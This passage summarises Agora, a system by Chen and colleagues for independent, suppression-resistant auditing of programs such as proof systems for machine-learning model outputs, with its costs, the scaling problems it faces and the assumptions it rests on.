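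Agora also addresses whether reports are independent and whether an operator can suppress them. Ten reports from people who all used the same software provide little more assurance than one, so the number of different methods matters. If 70 per cent of reports come from different methods, 21 reports on one part of a program have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least ten different methods. Chen and colleagues estimate that checking a program with 200 parts to this standard would cost $1.18, or $11.05 if only 10 per cent of the reports came from different methods. If the operator tries to suppress a bug report, the reviewer can run a copy of the service on their own protected hardware and publish the result on a blockchain. Publishing it would have cost about $234 on Ethereum in April 2024, and less than a cent on a cheaper network.

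A service like this could look for missing equations in a proof system. In the earlier example of a model that made five mistakes on a test, the puzzle would be to find a value of h that satisfies the equations and still gives y = 1. Without the second equation, h = 0 is a solution. Size could be a problem. One of the solvers that Chen and colleagues used ran out of time on a function with about 63,000 instructions, and a language model needs billions of equations. But a model repeats the same few operations many times, so reviewers could check each operation separately.

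Chen and colleagues have so far built only part of Agora, and they haven't built the part that plants puzzles. They assume that enough honest and capable people will take part and that the protected hardware is secure. The attacks on Intel and AMD chips give users reason to doubt that the hardware is secure. The share of reports that come from different methods is also an assumption, and users can't work it out from the number of reports. People who plant flaws to test reviewers can plant only the kinds they know about, so a reviewer could find every planted flaw and still miss the kinds those people don't know about.
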